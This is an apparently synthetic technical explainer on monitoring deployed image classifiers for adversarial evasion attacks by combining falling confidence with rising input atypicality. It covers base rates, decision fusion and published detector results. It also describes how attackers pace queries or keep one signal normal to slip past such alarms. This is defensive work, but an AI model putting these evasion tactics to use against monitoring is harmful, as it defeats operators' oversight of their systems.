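# Detecting adversarial attacks on deployed models from falling confidence and rising atypical inputs

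## The rule, its two signals and the attacks it is meant to catch

Anyone who can send inputs to a machine-learning model can try to make it answer wrongly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this an evasion attack and the altered input an adversarial example. For example, an attacker might alter a picture of a cat so that a person still recognises the cat but the model gives it a label the attacker chose. Operators of deployed models cannot check every input by hand, so they monitor summary signals. One monitoring rule uses two signals, the confidence of the model's predictions and how far the inputs differ from those the model normally receives. It raises an alert only when confidence falls and unfamiliar inputs become more common at the same time. The rule is meant to catch attacks with fewer false alarms than either signal gives alone.

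Suppose a company runs an image classifier behind an API, through which other programs send pictures and get labels back. The model's average confidence is normally 0.92, but one afternoon it falls to 0.88 within ten minutes. Over the same ten minutes, a score measuring how much the incoming pictures differ from the training data rises from its usual average of 2.0 to 2.8. Either change alone has many innocent explanations, but under the rule, both happening together is a reason to call a security engineer.

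### Confidence and atypicality, worked through for two photographs

Take a classifier with three possible answers, cat, dog and horse, and two photographs of a cat. One is ordinary and an attacker has altered the other. The numbers are invented, but the calculations are the standard ones. The network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

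$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For the ordinary photograph, logits of 4, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. For the altered photograph, logits of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 become 0.547, 0.331 and 0.122. Confidence is the largest probability, about 0.94 for the ordinary photograph and 0.55 for the altered one. Some monitors instead use the margin, the gap between the top two probabilities, or the entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and about 1.10 when three classes share it equally.

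None of these numbers can be trusted as the probability that the model is right. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. Real digits tended to score even higher, so confidence could still separate the two fairly well. The rule therefore compares a model's confidence with that model's normal level rather than with a fixed level. The drop in confidence can also be small. When *Defensive Perception* (2023) rotated handwritten digits by up to 90 degrees, the model's performance fell by more than 90% while its confidence fell by only 14%.

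Atypicality needs a different calculation. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, define the atypicality of an input $x$ as $-\max_y \log P(x \mid y)$: an input is atypical if it would be improbable under every class the model knows. Nobody has those probabilities for real photographs, so the usual approach is to estimate them from features, the list of numbers that a late layer of the network computes for each input. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit a bell curve to the features of each class, with a shared spread $\Sigma$, and measure the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre:

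$$d^2(x) = \min_c \,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

This is squared distance, except that differences count for more in directions where normal inputs vary little. Suppose there are only two features, uncorrelated and with variances of 1 and 0.25, and the cat centre is at (0, 0), with the other centres farther away. The ordinary photograph is at (0.5, 0.5), so its distance is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The altered photograph is at (1, 1.5), so its distance is 1 + 9 = 10. If the bell curves have equal spread, this distance ranks inputs in the same order as the definition of Yuksekgonul and colleagues.

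Reconstruction error is another atypicality score. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress normal inputs and rebuild them, and it tends to rebuild strange ones badly. In a four-pixel example, it might rebuild the ordinary photograph, (0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2), as (0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2), a mean squared error of 0.005. It might rebuild the altered one, (0.5, 0.9, 0.1, 0.7), as (0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), an error of 0.10. The software company Seldon documents a variant that compares the classifier's predictions on the input and on the rebuilt copy, and flags the input when they differ too much.

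Simple statistics of the input take the least computation. If the brightness of normal pictures averages 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the ordinary photograph is 0.4 standard deviations brighter than average and the altered one is 1.4, which few operators would raise an alarm over.

| Measure | Ordinary photograph | Altered photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence (largest probability) | 0.94 | 0.55 |
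| Margin between top two classes | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Entropy | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Squared distance to nearest class centre | 1.25 | 10 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| Brightness, in standard deviations from normal | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The altered photograph is a convenient example because it is atypical and also gets a low-confidence prediction, but the two don't always occur together. Yuksekgonul and colleagues sort inputs into four groups by confidence and atypicality. A picture that could equally be a hog or a comic book is typical but ambiguous. A toy hog unlike anything in the training data can still get a confident answer. The researchers also found that, among predictions of similar confidence, those on atypical inputs were less accurate, so atypicality adds information beyond confidence. Their inputs were rare or odd, not hostile, and legitimate users send such inputs too.

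### The rule, step by step

1. Collect a baseline. Record confidence and atypicality over a period of normal traffic, preferably one that includes nights, weekends and busy hours, and cut the record into windows. A window is a fixed stretch of traffic, by time or by number of inputs. Here it is 1,000 consecutive inputs.
2. Summarise each window by its average confidence and its average atypicality score. The share of inputs above some atypicality cut-off would also do.
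3. Set a threshold for each signal. Suppose that 1% of baseline windows have an average confidence below 0.90, and 1% have an average atypicality above 2.4. Those become the thresholds. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide from a non-profit software-security organisation, recommends much the same for detectors of unusual input: run the detector on normal use, and put the threshold where the rate of false alarms is still acceptable.
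4. Compare every new window with both thresholds, and send an alert only if the window crosses both. This is the combined alarm.

None of this requires the right answers, which operators rarely have while a model is running. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct failing medical models, describes the general form of such label-free monitoring. A monitor compares the distribution of outputs in the current window with that of a reference period, and reports a change when the difference exceeds a set limit. The combined alarm makes one such comparison for outputs and another for inputs, and goes off only when both differences exceed their limits.

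Both do in the opening case. If 100 of the 1,000 inputs in a window resemble the altered photograph and the rest are average, mean confidence is 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.55, or about 0.88, and mean atypicality is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 10, or 2.8.

Two other rules use the same signals and are easily confused with the combined alarm. All three can be compared by rescaling the signals so that each threshold is 1. Let $u$ be the fall in average confidence below 0.92, divided by 0.02, and let $v$ be the rise in average atypicality above 2.0, divided by 0.4. The combined alarm fires when the smaller of $u$ and $v$ exceeds 1, and an either-signal alarm fires when the larger one does. An additive rule fires when $u + v$ exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 2. With that threshold, every window that triggers the combined alarm also triggers the additive rule, and every window that triggers the additive rule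 also triggers the either-signal alarm.

The difference matters when only one signal changes. Take a window with average confidence of 0.915 and average atypicality of 4.0. Here $u$ is 0.25 and $v$ is 5, so the inputs are very unfamiliar but the model is almost as confident as usual. The additive rule and the either-signal alarm both fire, but the combined alarm does not. The additive rule can also use learned weights. Lee and colleagues compute a distance at every layer of the network and add the distances with weights fitted on validation examples, so a layer that contributes nothing gets a weight near zero. The combined alarm cannot discount an uninformative signal in this way. If confidence does not fall during an attack, no amount of atypicality will set it off. With the same thresholds, it can never give more false alarms or catch more attacks than either signal alone.

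Because the rule averages each signal over a window, the inputs that lower confidence need not be the ones that raise atypicality. A hundred ambiguous but ordinary pictures, together with a hundred strange pictures that get confident answers, would trigger the combined alarm although no single input has both properties. The alarm also doesn't identify a cause. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists blurred cameras, unexpected fog and night-time images among the things that change a model's inputs without an attacker. Such a distribution shift can move both signals at once, which limits how many of the first signal's false alarms the second can screen out.

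Researchers have mostly tested the parts of this rule (a confidence score, a distance, a comparison of windows) and seldom the conjunction.

### One crafted input, a long search, a flood

Attacks reach a model in different patterns, and the pattern largely decides whether a window can register them.

The attack that changes the two signals least is a single crafted input. Adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, so the attacker can build the input offline on a substitute model and send it once. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, call this a zero-query attack. The input may well have high atypicality or low confidence, but in a window of 1,000 inputs, one copy of the altered photograph lowers average confidence by only 0.0004 and raises average atypicality by only 0.008. Statistical tests on groups of inputs have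 the same limit. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that adversarial examples as a group differ from normal data, but that the test weakens as the group shrinks and cannot identify which inputs are adversarial. To catch a single adversarial input, an operator has to score each input individually.

In a query-based attack, the attacker repeatedly submits an input, reads the model's answer and adjusts the input slightly. Some attacks use the model's confidence scores and others only its labels. NIST says recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, while OWASP mentions thousands for an attacker who knows nothing about the model. The effect on confidence depends on the method. A label-only attack may follow the boundary between two classes, where the top two probabilities are nearly equal, so one would expect low confidence. OWASP, however, describes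 a general increase in confidence over the series of queries as typical of such attacks. Atypicality may hardly change if each input is a slightly altered version of a normal picture.

This attacker also benefits from sending queries slowly. In the worked example, it takes 55 inputs like the altered photograph to bring a window's average confidence below its threshold. An attacker who sends 20 per window stays well short of 55 and can finish a search of 1,000 queries in 50 windows.

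The combined alarm looks best suited to a flood of crafted inputs, from one account or many, since enough of them can shift both averages. NIST reports, for example, that in the second half of 2020 the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Spread evenly, that is about 435 a day. Whether that would count as a flood depends on how much honest traffic arrived in the same window.

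Even a flood of adversarial inputs may not change both signals. OWASP warns that detecting anomalous input often fails against evasion, because attackers design adversarial examples to resemble normal ones. Visible patches on an image are a partial exception. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) points out that an attacker who can change the input can usually also change the size of the logits, and with it the confidence.

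### Two senses of "unusual"

An input can be unusual because it is far from the training data or because it is suspiciously close to a recent query. OWASP treats these as separate controls, one for anomalous inputs and one for unwanted series of inputs.

Suppose an attacker starts from the ordinary photograph at (0.5, 0.5) and sends a variant at (0.51, 0.5). Its atypicality score is 1.26, well within the normal range, but the variant is only 0.01 away from the previous query. Few honest users send near-copies of the same picture hundreds of times, so Chen and colleagues built a detector that compares each new query with the same user's earlier ones. It computes the average distance to the nearest earlier queries and flags the new query if that average is too small. Detection that keeps a history of queries is called stateful.

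The atypicality score in the combined alarm normally measures distance from the training data or from the baseline. Such a monitor can miss a query search that uses only normal-looking pictures. When a system is said to detect "unusual inputs", it is worth checking which of the two distances it computes.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 windows, 20 of which contain an attack. It fires in 12 of those 20 and in 30 of the 9,980 harmless ones. The detection rate is the share of attacks that trigger an alarm, 12 out of 20 or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless windows that trigger one, 30 out of 9,980 or 0.3%. Precision is the share of alarms that come from real attacks, 12 out of 42 or 29%. About seven in ten alerts that reach the on-call engineer are therefore false, even though the false-positive rate is low.

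All three figures depend on the thresholds. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input. If two attacks score 10 and 3, and three harmless inputs score 1, 2 and 4, the attack scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Hendrycks and Gimpel's noise, with its 91% confidence, still gave an AUROC of 0.90. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score harmless inputs above attacks. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), treating low confidence as a sign of attack gave an AUROC of 0.023 against a standard attack that makes the model very confident in the wrong class.

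AUROC has two drawbacks for judging the combined alarm. It does not reflect how rare attacks are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel caution against relying on it when one class greatly outnumbers the other. It also describes a single score, whereas the combined alarm has two thresholds. Ranking windows by the smaller of $u$ and $v$ avoids this second problem. Separate AUROCs for confidence and atypicality are not enough to work out the combined alarm's performance, because it depends on how often both signals are wrong in the same window.

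## What probability theory says about combining two alarms

Let $A$ be the event that the confidence alarm fires in a window, and $B$ the event that the atypicality alarm fires in the same window. The combined alarm's false-positive rate is then

$$P(A \text{ and } B \mid \text{no attack}) = P(A \mid \text{no attack}) \times P(B \mid A, \text{no attack})$$

The last factor is the share of the confidence alarm's false alarms in which the atypicality alarm also fires. It equals the atypicality alarm's ordinary false-positive rate only if the two alarms fire independently in harmless windows. In that case, if each alarm fires in 1% of harmless windows, both fire in 0.01 × 0.01 of them, or one in 10,000, compared with one in 100 for either alarm alone. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), a thesis on networks of sensors, gives the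 same product for a rule that needs every sensor to agree, provided that each sensor decides independently of the others.

Independence means that a false alarm from one signal says nothing about whether the other signal is giving one as well. Where the alarms are correlated, the formula gains a second term. If $a$ and $b$ are the two false-positive rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the alarms in harmless windows, then

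$$P(A \text{ and } B \mid \text{no attack}) = ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

If two alarms each have a false-alarm rate of 1% and their false alarms are uncorrelated, requiring both to fire lowers the rate to 0.01%, a hundredfold improvement over a single alarm. With a correlation of 0.1, the combined rate is 0.11%, and the improvement is only about ninefold. At 0.5 the combined rate is 0.5%, and at 1 the second alarm adds nothing.

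Confidence and atypicality are unlikely to be independent, because the same network usually computes both from the same inputs. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) combines several scores from one model and describes the resulting test values as "highly dependent" for this reason. Averaging over windows adds another source of dependence, because any change in traffic changes the input to both signals at once.

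### An example with 10,000 windows

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 10,000 windows, one holds an attack, 20 hold a harmless distribution shift, such as fog in front of a set of cameras, and the remaining 9,979 hold neither. In these quiet windows each alarm fires 1% of the time, independently of the other. Each alarm fires in 80% of shifts and 70% of attacks, and both fire together in 60% of shifts and 50% of attacks. The average number of combined alarms is then

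$$9{,}979 \times 0.0001 + 20 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.5 \approx 1.0 + 12 + 0.5 = 13.5$$

Only 0.5 of these 13.5 come from an attack, so precision is about 3.7%.

| Rule | Alarms in quiet windows | Alarms in shifts | Alarms in attacks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm alone | 99.8 | 16 | 0.7 | 0.6% |
| Combined alarm (both) | 1.0 | 12 | 0.5 | 3.7% |
| Either-signal alarm | 198.6 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.4% |

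The combined alarm removes 99% of the false alarms that a single alarm raises in quiet windows, but only a quarter of those during shifts. Combining the signals filters out random noise but does little about harmless events that move both signals. These events cause 12 of every 13 remaining false alarms.

An operator in this position gains far more from recognising shifts such as fog than from fine-tuning thresholds. Precision would rise only to 4% if neither alarm ever fired in a quiet window, but to about 33% if the combined alarm instead stopped firing during shifts.

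The dependence in this example is easy to miss. An engineer who tested the alarms only in quiet windows would find them independent. Over all harmless windows, each alarm fires 1.16% of the time, and multiplying the two rates predicts 1.3 false alarms, but the true number is 13. A correlation of only 0.10 produces this tenfold error. It arises because there are two kinds of harmless window, quiet windows and shifts. Once one alarm has fired, the window is much more likely to be a shift, so the other alarm fires in 11% of cases instead of 1.16%. The alarms' behavior within shifts doesn't create the correlation, since independent alarms would fire together in 64% of shifts, slightly more than the 60% assumed here.

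The combined alarm has higher precision but catches 50% of attacks instead of 70%. A stricter threshold on a single signal would also reduce both false alarms and detections. A fair test of the second signal would therefore be to tighten the single alarm's threshold until its false-positive rate matched the combined alarm's 0.13%, and then check whether it still caught half of the attacks. The invented numbers give only one threshold per signal, so they are not enough for this test.

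### Why rare attacks make most alarms false

The alarm fires in only 0.13% of harmless windows, but its precision is just 3.7% because harmless windows outnumber attacks by 9,999 to one. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about systems that detect break-ins on computer networks. He starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 sick people test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

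Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion. A detector that caught all of them and gave a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces precision only to 58%. Raising the false-positive rate to one in 1,000 reduces precision to about 2%, even with perfect detection. When attacks are this rare, the false-positive rate affects precision far more than the detection rate does.

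The same calculation is easier to follow in odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm})}{P(\text{no attack} \mid \text{alarm})} = \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{no attack})} \times \frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

In the worked example, the odds of an attack start at 1 to 9,999. An alert from one alarm multiplies them by about 60, and an alert from the combined alarm multiplies them by about 385. If the alarms had been independent over all harmless windows, the combined multiplier would have been about 3,650 and precision about 27%. An operator who assumed independence would therefore expect seven times the precision that the alarm delivers. A combined alarm that catches 50% of attacks would need a false-positive rate of 0.005%, or one false alarm in 20,000 harmless windows, for half of its alerts to be real.

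How much low precision matters depends partly on the people who answer the alerts. With ten-minute windows, 10,000 windows last about 70 days, so the combined alarm would go off roughly once every five days and a single alarm more than once a day. An engineer has time to investigate one alert every five days, even if nearly all of them are false. Axelsson thought that low precision would still teach security staff to ignore alarms, even when there were few enough to investigate. He based this on studies of operators in settings such as power stations, paper mills and ships, and had no experiments on intrusion detection. He took those studies to suggest that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half of its alarms were false.

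Erbacher and colleagues (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argued that researchers should analyse false positives as closely as true ones. The worked example supports this advice, because false alarms from noise and from fog need different remedies and a single false-positive rate does not distinguish them.

When no alarm fires, the low chance of an attack mostly reflects how rare attacks are. In the example, a window has a 0.01% chance of containing an attack before anyone checks the alarm, and a 0.005% chance if no combined alarm fires. These figures treat each window separately, whereas methods such as CUSUM, which keeps a running total of small deviations, carry evidence from one window to the next.

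### When to require both signals, either one or a weighted sum

Engineers who combined the decisions of several sensors faced the same choice decades ago. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the best rule for combining yes-or-no decisions from detectors whose thresholds are already fixed. Suppose alarm $i$ has detection rate $D_i$ and false-positive rate $F_i$. If it fires, it contributes $\ln(D_i/F_i)$ to a total. If it stays silent, it contributes $\ln\big((1-D_i)/(1-F_i)\big)$, which is negative for any useful alarm. The operator should send an alert when

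$$\sum_{i\ \text{fired}} \ln\frac{D_i}{F_i} + \sum_{i\ \text{silent}} \ln\frac{1-D_i}{1-F_i} > \ln\left(\frac{P(\text{no attack})}{P(\text{attack})} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a missed attack}}\right)$$

The left side is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable this pattern of alarms is during an attack than without one. The logarithm turns a product of ratios into a weighted sum. Viswanathan and Varshney's review *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (1997) shows that the weights depend on the quality of each sensor's decisions, so a reliable alarm gets more weight than an unreliable one.

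Take the two alarms from the worked example, each with a detection rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 1.16%, and assume for now that they are independent. An alarm that fires adds 4.10 and a silent one subtracts 1.19. If both fire, the likelihood ratio is about 3,650. If only one fires it is about 18, and if neither does it is about 0.09. The best rule then depends on costs:

- If a missed attack costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 10. One alarm is enough, so the either-signal alarm is best.
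- If it costs 100 times as much, the ratio has to exceed 100. The combined alarm is best.
- If the two cost the same, the ratio has to exceed 9,999. Even both alarms together do not justify an alert.

The combined alarm is thus the right choice if a missed attack is as bad as about 3 to 545 false alarms. Dependence between the alarms narrows that range. With the true frequencies from the example, the likelihood ratio when both alarms fire is 385 rather than the 3,650 calculated under independence, and the range runs from 26 to about 514. An operator who considers a missed attack as bad as ten false alarms would therefore send alerts if they assumed independence, even though those alerts would do more harm than good on average.

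*Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions under which the rule is optimal: the detectors are fixed, their decisions are independent of each other both during an attack and when there is none, and their detection and false-positive rates are known. Harmless shifts violate the independence condition. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Kam, Zhu and Gray, 1992) extends the rule to correlated decisions by adding terms for the correlations. The extended rule reduces to Chair and Varshney's when the correlations are zero. With only two alarms, an operator can skip the formula and count how often both, only one or neither fires, first in the baseline and then in simulated attacks. The baseline must include harmless shifts, or the operator will repeat the error of the engineer who looked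 only at quiet windows.

Known detection rates are harder to obtain. *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013) treats the full likelihood-ratio rule as an optimistic upper limit on performance, because in practice we may not know how often a sensor detects the event. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* describes a way to estimate the rates during operation by checking each detector against the combined decision of all the others. With two alarms, each would be checked against the other, so a shift that set off both would count as a correct detection for both.

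Attackers make the problem worse, because the detection rate depends on which attack they choose. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the alarm and plans around it, can evade one that requires both signals by keeping either signal normal, but has to keep both normal to evade one that either signal can trigger.

Weights matter when the alarms differ in quality. Suppose the atypicality alarm catches 70% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1%, the confidence alarm catches 30% with a rate of 5%, and the two are again independent. The likelihood ratio is 420 if both fire, 52 if only the atypicality alarm fires and 1.8 if only the confidence alarm does. If a missed attack is as bad as 500 false alarms, the ratio has to exceed 20 to justify an alert, so the best rule is to follow the atypicality alarm and ignore the other. Requiring both to fire would miss attacks that the atypicality alarm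 catches alone.

All of these rules start from yes-or-no alarms. Abdelkader and colleagues point out that reducing a measurement to yes or no discards information, and that combining the measurements themselves typically detects more. An operator with both scores could therefore add them instead of comparing each with a threshold. Whether this helps depends on how an attack changes the scores. Magesh and colleagues show how adding can fail, using two independent scores that each normally follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If an attack raises one score by 1 and lowers the other by 1, their sum has the same distribution as before, so a test on the sum flags attacks only at its false-positive rate.

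The table extends their example to all three rules, with thresholds that give each rule a false-positive rate of 5%. A positive change is one in the direction the alarm is designed to detect, so for confidence it means a fall.

| Effect of the attack on the two scores | Both | Sum | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 35% | 41% | 31% |
| +2 and 0 | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| +1 and −1 | 2% | 5% | 17% |

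Requiring both alarms to fire is not the best rule in any row. When both scores rise equally, the likelihood ratio depends only on their sum, so no rule can detect more attacks than a threshold on the sum at the same false-positive rate. The bottom row resembles an attack that uses unusual inputs and makes the model more confident than normal, so the combined alarm fires less often during the attack than in harmless traffic.

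Real noise may not follow a bell curve, and the combined alarm has an advantage when harmless causes push one signal very far. In the rescaled units used earlier, where each threshold is 1, suppose an attack gives 1.5 for both signals, and a batch of corrupted but harmless uploads gives 0.2 for confidence and 10 for atypicality. Any threshold on the sum that is low enough to catch the attack, which totals 3, also catches the uploads, which total 10.2. The combined alarm fires only for the attack. The case for requiring both signals is therefore strongest where most false alarms come from large changes in one signal at a time. An operator can check the baseline to see whether they do.

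Magesh and colleagues use a version of the either-signal rule in their detector. For each score, they compute roughly the share of normal examples that scored at least as high as the new input. They flag the input if any of these shares is small enough, with cut-offs that depend on the number of scores. The method needs no examples of attacks, and it has a mathematical limit on false alarms that holds however strongly the scores depend on one another. But that limit applies only to inputs from the normal distribution. An input from a harmless shift is outside that distribution, so flagging it counts as a correct detection. In the worked example, such a guarantee could limit false alarms in the 9,979 quiet windows but not in the 20 shifts.

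### Why detecting every adversarial example may be as hard as resisting them

The calculations so far take detection rates as given. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a way to judge whether a claimed rate is plausible. It proves that anyone with a sufficiently good detector of altered inputs could use it to build a classifier that resists alterations half as large, although many researchers had regarded detection as easier than correct classification. Such classifiers have proved very hard to build, so a claimed detection rate that implies one deserves suspicion.

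The proof treats a detector as a classifier with one extra answer, "reject". The detector is robust for an input up to distance $\epsilon$ if it labels the unaltered input correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within that distance. Rejecting the unaltered input counts as an error, so a detector cannot succeed by rejecting everything. A combined alarm that rejects individual inputs with both low confidence and high atypicality is a detector in this sense, so the theorem covers it regardless of how many signals it uses.

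The construction is easiest to follow on a line. Suppose the original photograph of a cat is at position 0, and the detector is robust for it up to a distance of 2. An attacker moves the photograph to 0.9. The new classifier, which has to resist alterations of up to 1, works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the altered photograph. If it returns a label, use that label. It must be "cat", because 0.9 is within 2 of the original.
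2. If the detector rejects the photograph, search every position within 1 of it, from −0.1 to 1.9, for one that the detector accepts. Use the label it gives there.

The search always finds something, because the original photograph at 0 is within the range and the detector accepts it. It never finds a wrong label, because the whole range is within 2 of the original. The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions, since two steps of at most $\epsilon/2$ cannot lead farther than $\epsilon$ from the start. The theorem does not extend to adversarial patches, because the usual measure of distance for them, the number of adjoining pixels changed, does not obey this rule.

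This classifier may be far too slow to run. A real image has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the detector is usually a neural network with no simple structure to guide the search. Trying just three values for each of the 784 pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit would take about $10^{374}$ runs of the detector. Tramèr therefore does not claim that a good detector can be turned into a classifier that is usable in practice.

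The argument is persuasive because the construction needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that, on current evidence, a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, so even a slow classifier with record-breaking robustness would be surprising. He also proves a converse, that a classifier robust up to $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector robust up to $\epsilon$. This detector also relies on a slow search, and it may reject more unaltered inputs.

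Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied that a classifier could be made much more robust than the best then available. For example, Lee and colleagues' detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, and its results on small colour photographs implied a classifier with at least 81% accuracy when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 59%. This gap does not prove that any of the 12 detectors fails, but Tramèr considers it more likely that the tests were too weak than that one of the detectors was a breakthrough, since most tests used a fixed set of attacks and not attackers who adapted to the detector. Other researchers later broke several of the detectors with stronger attacks.

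The theorem does not cover detectors that use the history of queries. The construction runs the detector on many neighbouring inputs and works only if the detector's answer for each input does not depend on earlier queries. A stateful detector's answer can change with every query, and the search itself could trigger it. Chen and colleagues developed their stateful defence because earlier work had assumed that a defence must judge each example alone. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on the detection rates that a broad class of stateful defences can reach.

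The theorem also doesn't cover a combined alarm that averages over windows, because the alarm's result depends on the other inputs in the window. Such an alarm also has a different task: it only has to recognise enough adversarial examples to move both averages, rather than every one.

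## Laboratory tests that score one input at a time

Most laboratory tests of attack detectors score each input individually and measure how well the scores distinguish attacked inputs from normal ones. The combined alarm averages its scores over a window, so these tests provide only indirect evidence about how well it works. They do show whether attacks lower confidence and raise atypicality, the changes the alarm is designed to detect, and whether both changes occur on the same inputs.

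### Why an attack may lower confidence or raise it

Take a model with two classes, cat and dog. Only the difference between its two logits matters. Call it $z$, with positive values meaning cat. Confidence is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-|z|}}$$

A photograph of a cat with $z = 3$ gets the label "cat" with a confidence of 0.95. If an attacker alters the photograph until $z = -0.1$, just past the boundary between the classes, the model labels it "dog" with a confidence of 0.525. If the attacker continues to $z = -3$, the confidence in "dog" rises to 0.95, the same as the original confidence in the correct label.

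In the opening example, a hundred low-confidence answers among 1,000 inputs set off the confidence alarm. A hundred inputs answered with 0.95 confidence would raise the window's average from 0.92 to 0.923, and more of them would raise it further.

How far an attack goes past the decision boundary depends on the method. Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) point out in *SafetyNet* that the DeepFool attack changes an input just enough to switch the label, so the model's wrong answers have low confidence. Two other standard attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), don't stop at the boundary. FGSM takes one step, moving every pixel up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the model's error. PGD takes several smaller steps of this kind and keeps the total change to each pixel within a fixed limit.

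A simple model shows why the size of that limit matters. Suppose $z$ is a weighted sum of 1,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, with weights that average 0.1 in size. If every pixel moves by 0.031 in the harmful direction, about 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the small changes add up and lower $z$ by 0.031 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 3.1. The cat's $z$ falls from 3 to −0.1, which is a wrong answer with low confidence. Moving every pixel by 0.06, about twice as far, lowers it to −3, which is a wrong answer with high confidence.

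Real networks behave similarly. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* reports PGD attacks at three limits on 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives the AUROC for telling attacked photographs from normal ones, first by low confidence and then by Mahalanobis distance, the atypicality score described earlier. Instead of attacked photographs, the last row uses harmless pictures of house numbers from the SVHN collection, which the networks had not been trained to recognise.

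| Compared with normal photographs | Low confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, pixels change by up to 2 out of 255 | 0.370 | 0.723 |
| PGD, up to 4 | 0.105 | 0.800 |
| PGD, up to 8 | 0.023 | 0.875 |
| House numbers, no attack | 0.890 | 0.889 |

As the attack gets stronger, the photographs become more atypical and the model becomes more confident. The combined alarm goes off only when confidence falls, so it is least able to catch the strongest of these attacks.

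If the detector scores inputs individually, the AUROC also caps its detection rate. Suppose the operator sets the confidence threshold so that 1% of normal photographs fall below it. Every attacked photograph below the threshold then has lower confidence than 99% of normal ones, so the AUROC must be at least 0.99 times the share of attacked photographs below the threshold. With an AUROC of 0.023, that share is at most 2.3%, and also requiring high atypicality can only reduce the share detected. The maximum is 10.6% at the limit of 4 and 37% at the limit of 2.

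A window full of house-number images should lower average confidence and raise average atypicality, which are the changes the alarm is designed to detect. On these networks, the alarm is therefore better suited to detecting a harmless change in what the images show than a PGD attack. It should work better against attacks that stop near the decision boundary, such as DeepFool, than against PGD.

### Do complementary signals favour "either" over "both"?

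Two papers from 2017 suggested that confidence and atypicality catch different attacks. In one, *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman and colleagues combined a density score and an uncertainty score in a weighted sum with learned weights. The density score measures how close an input's features lie to those of training examples with the predicted label, and was meant to catch inputs far from the normal examples of a class. The uncertainty score measures how much the network's predictions vary over repeated runs with random units switched off, and was meant to catch inputs near a class boundary. They reported AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.93 for the combined score.

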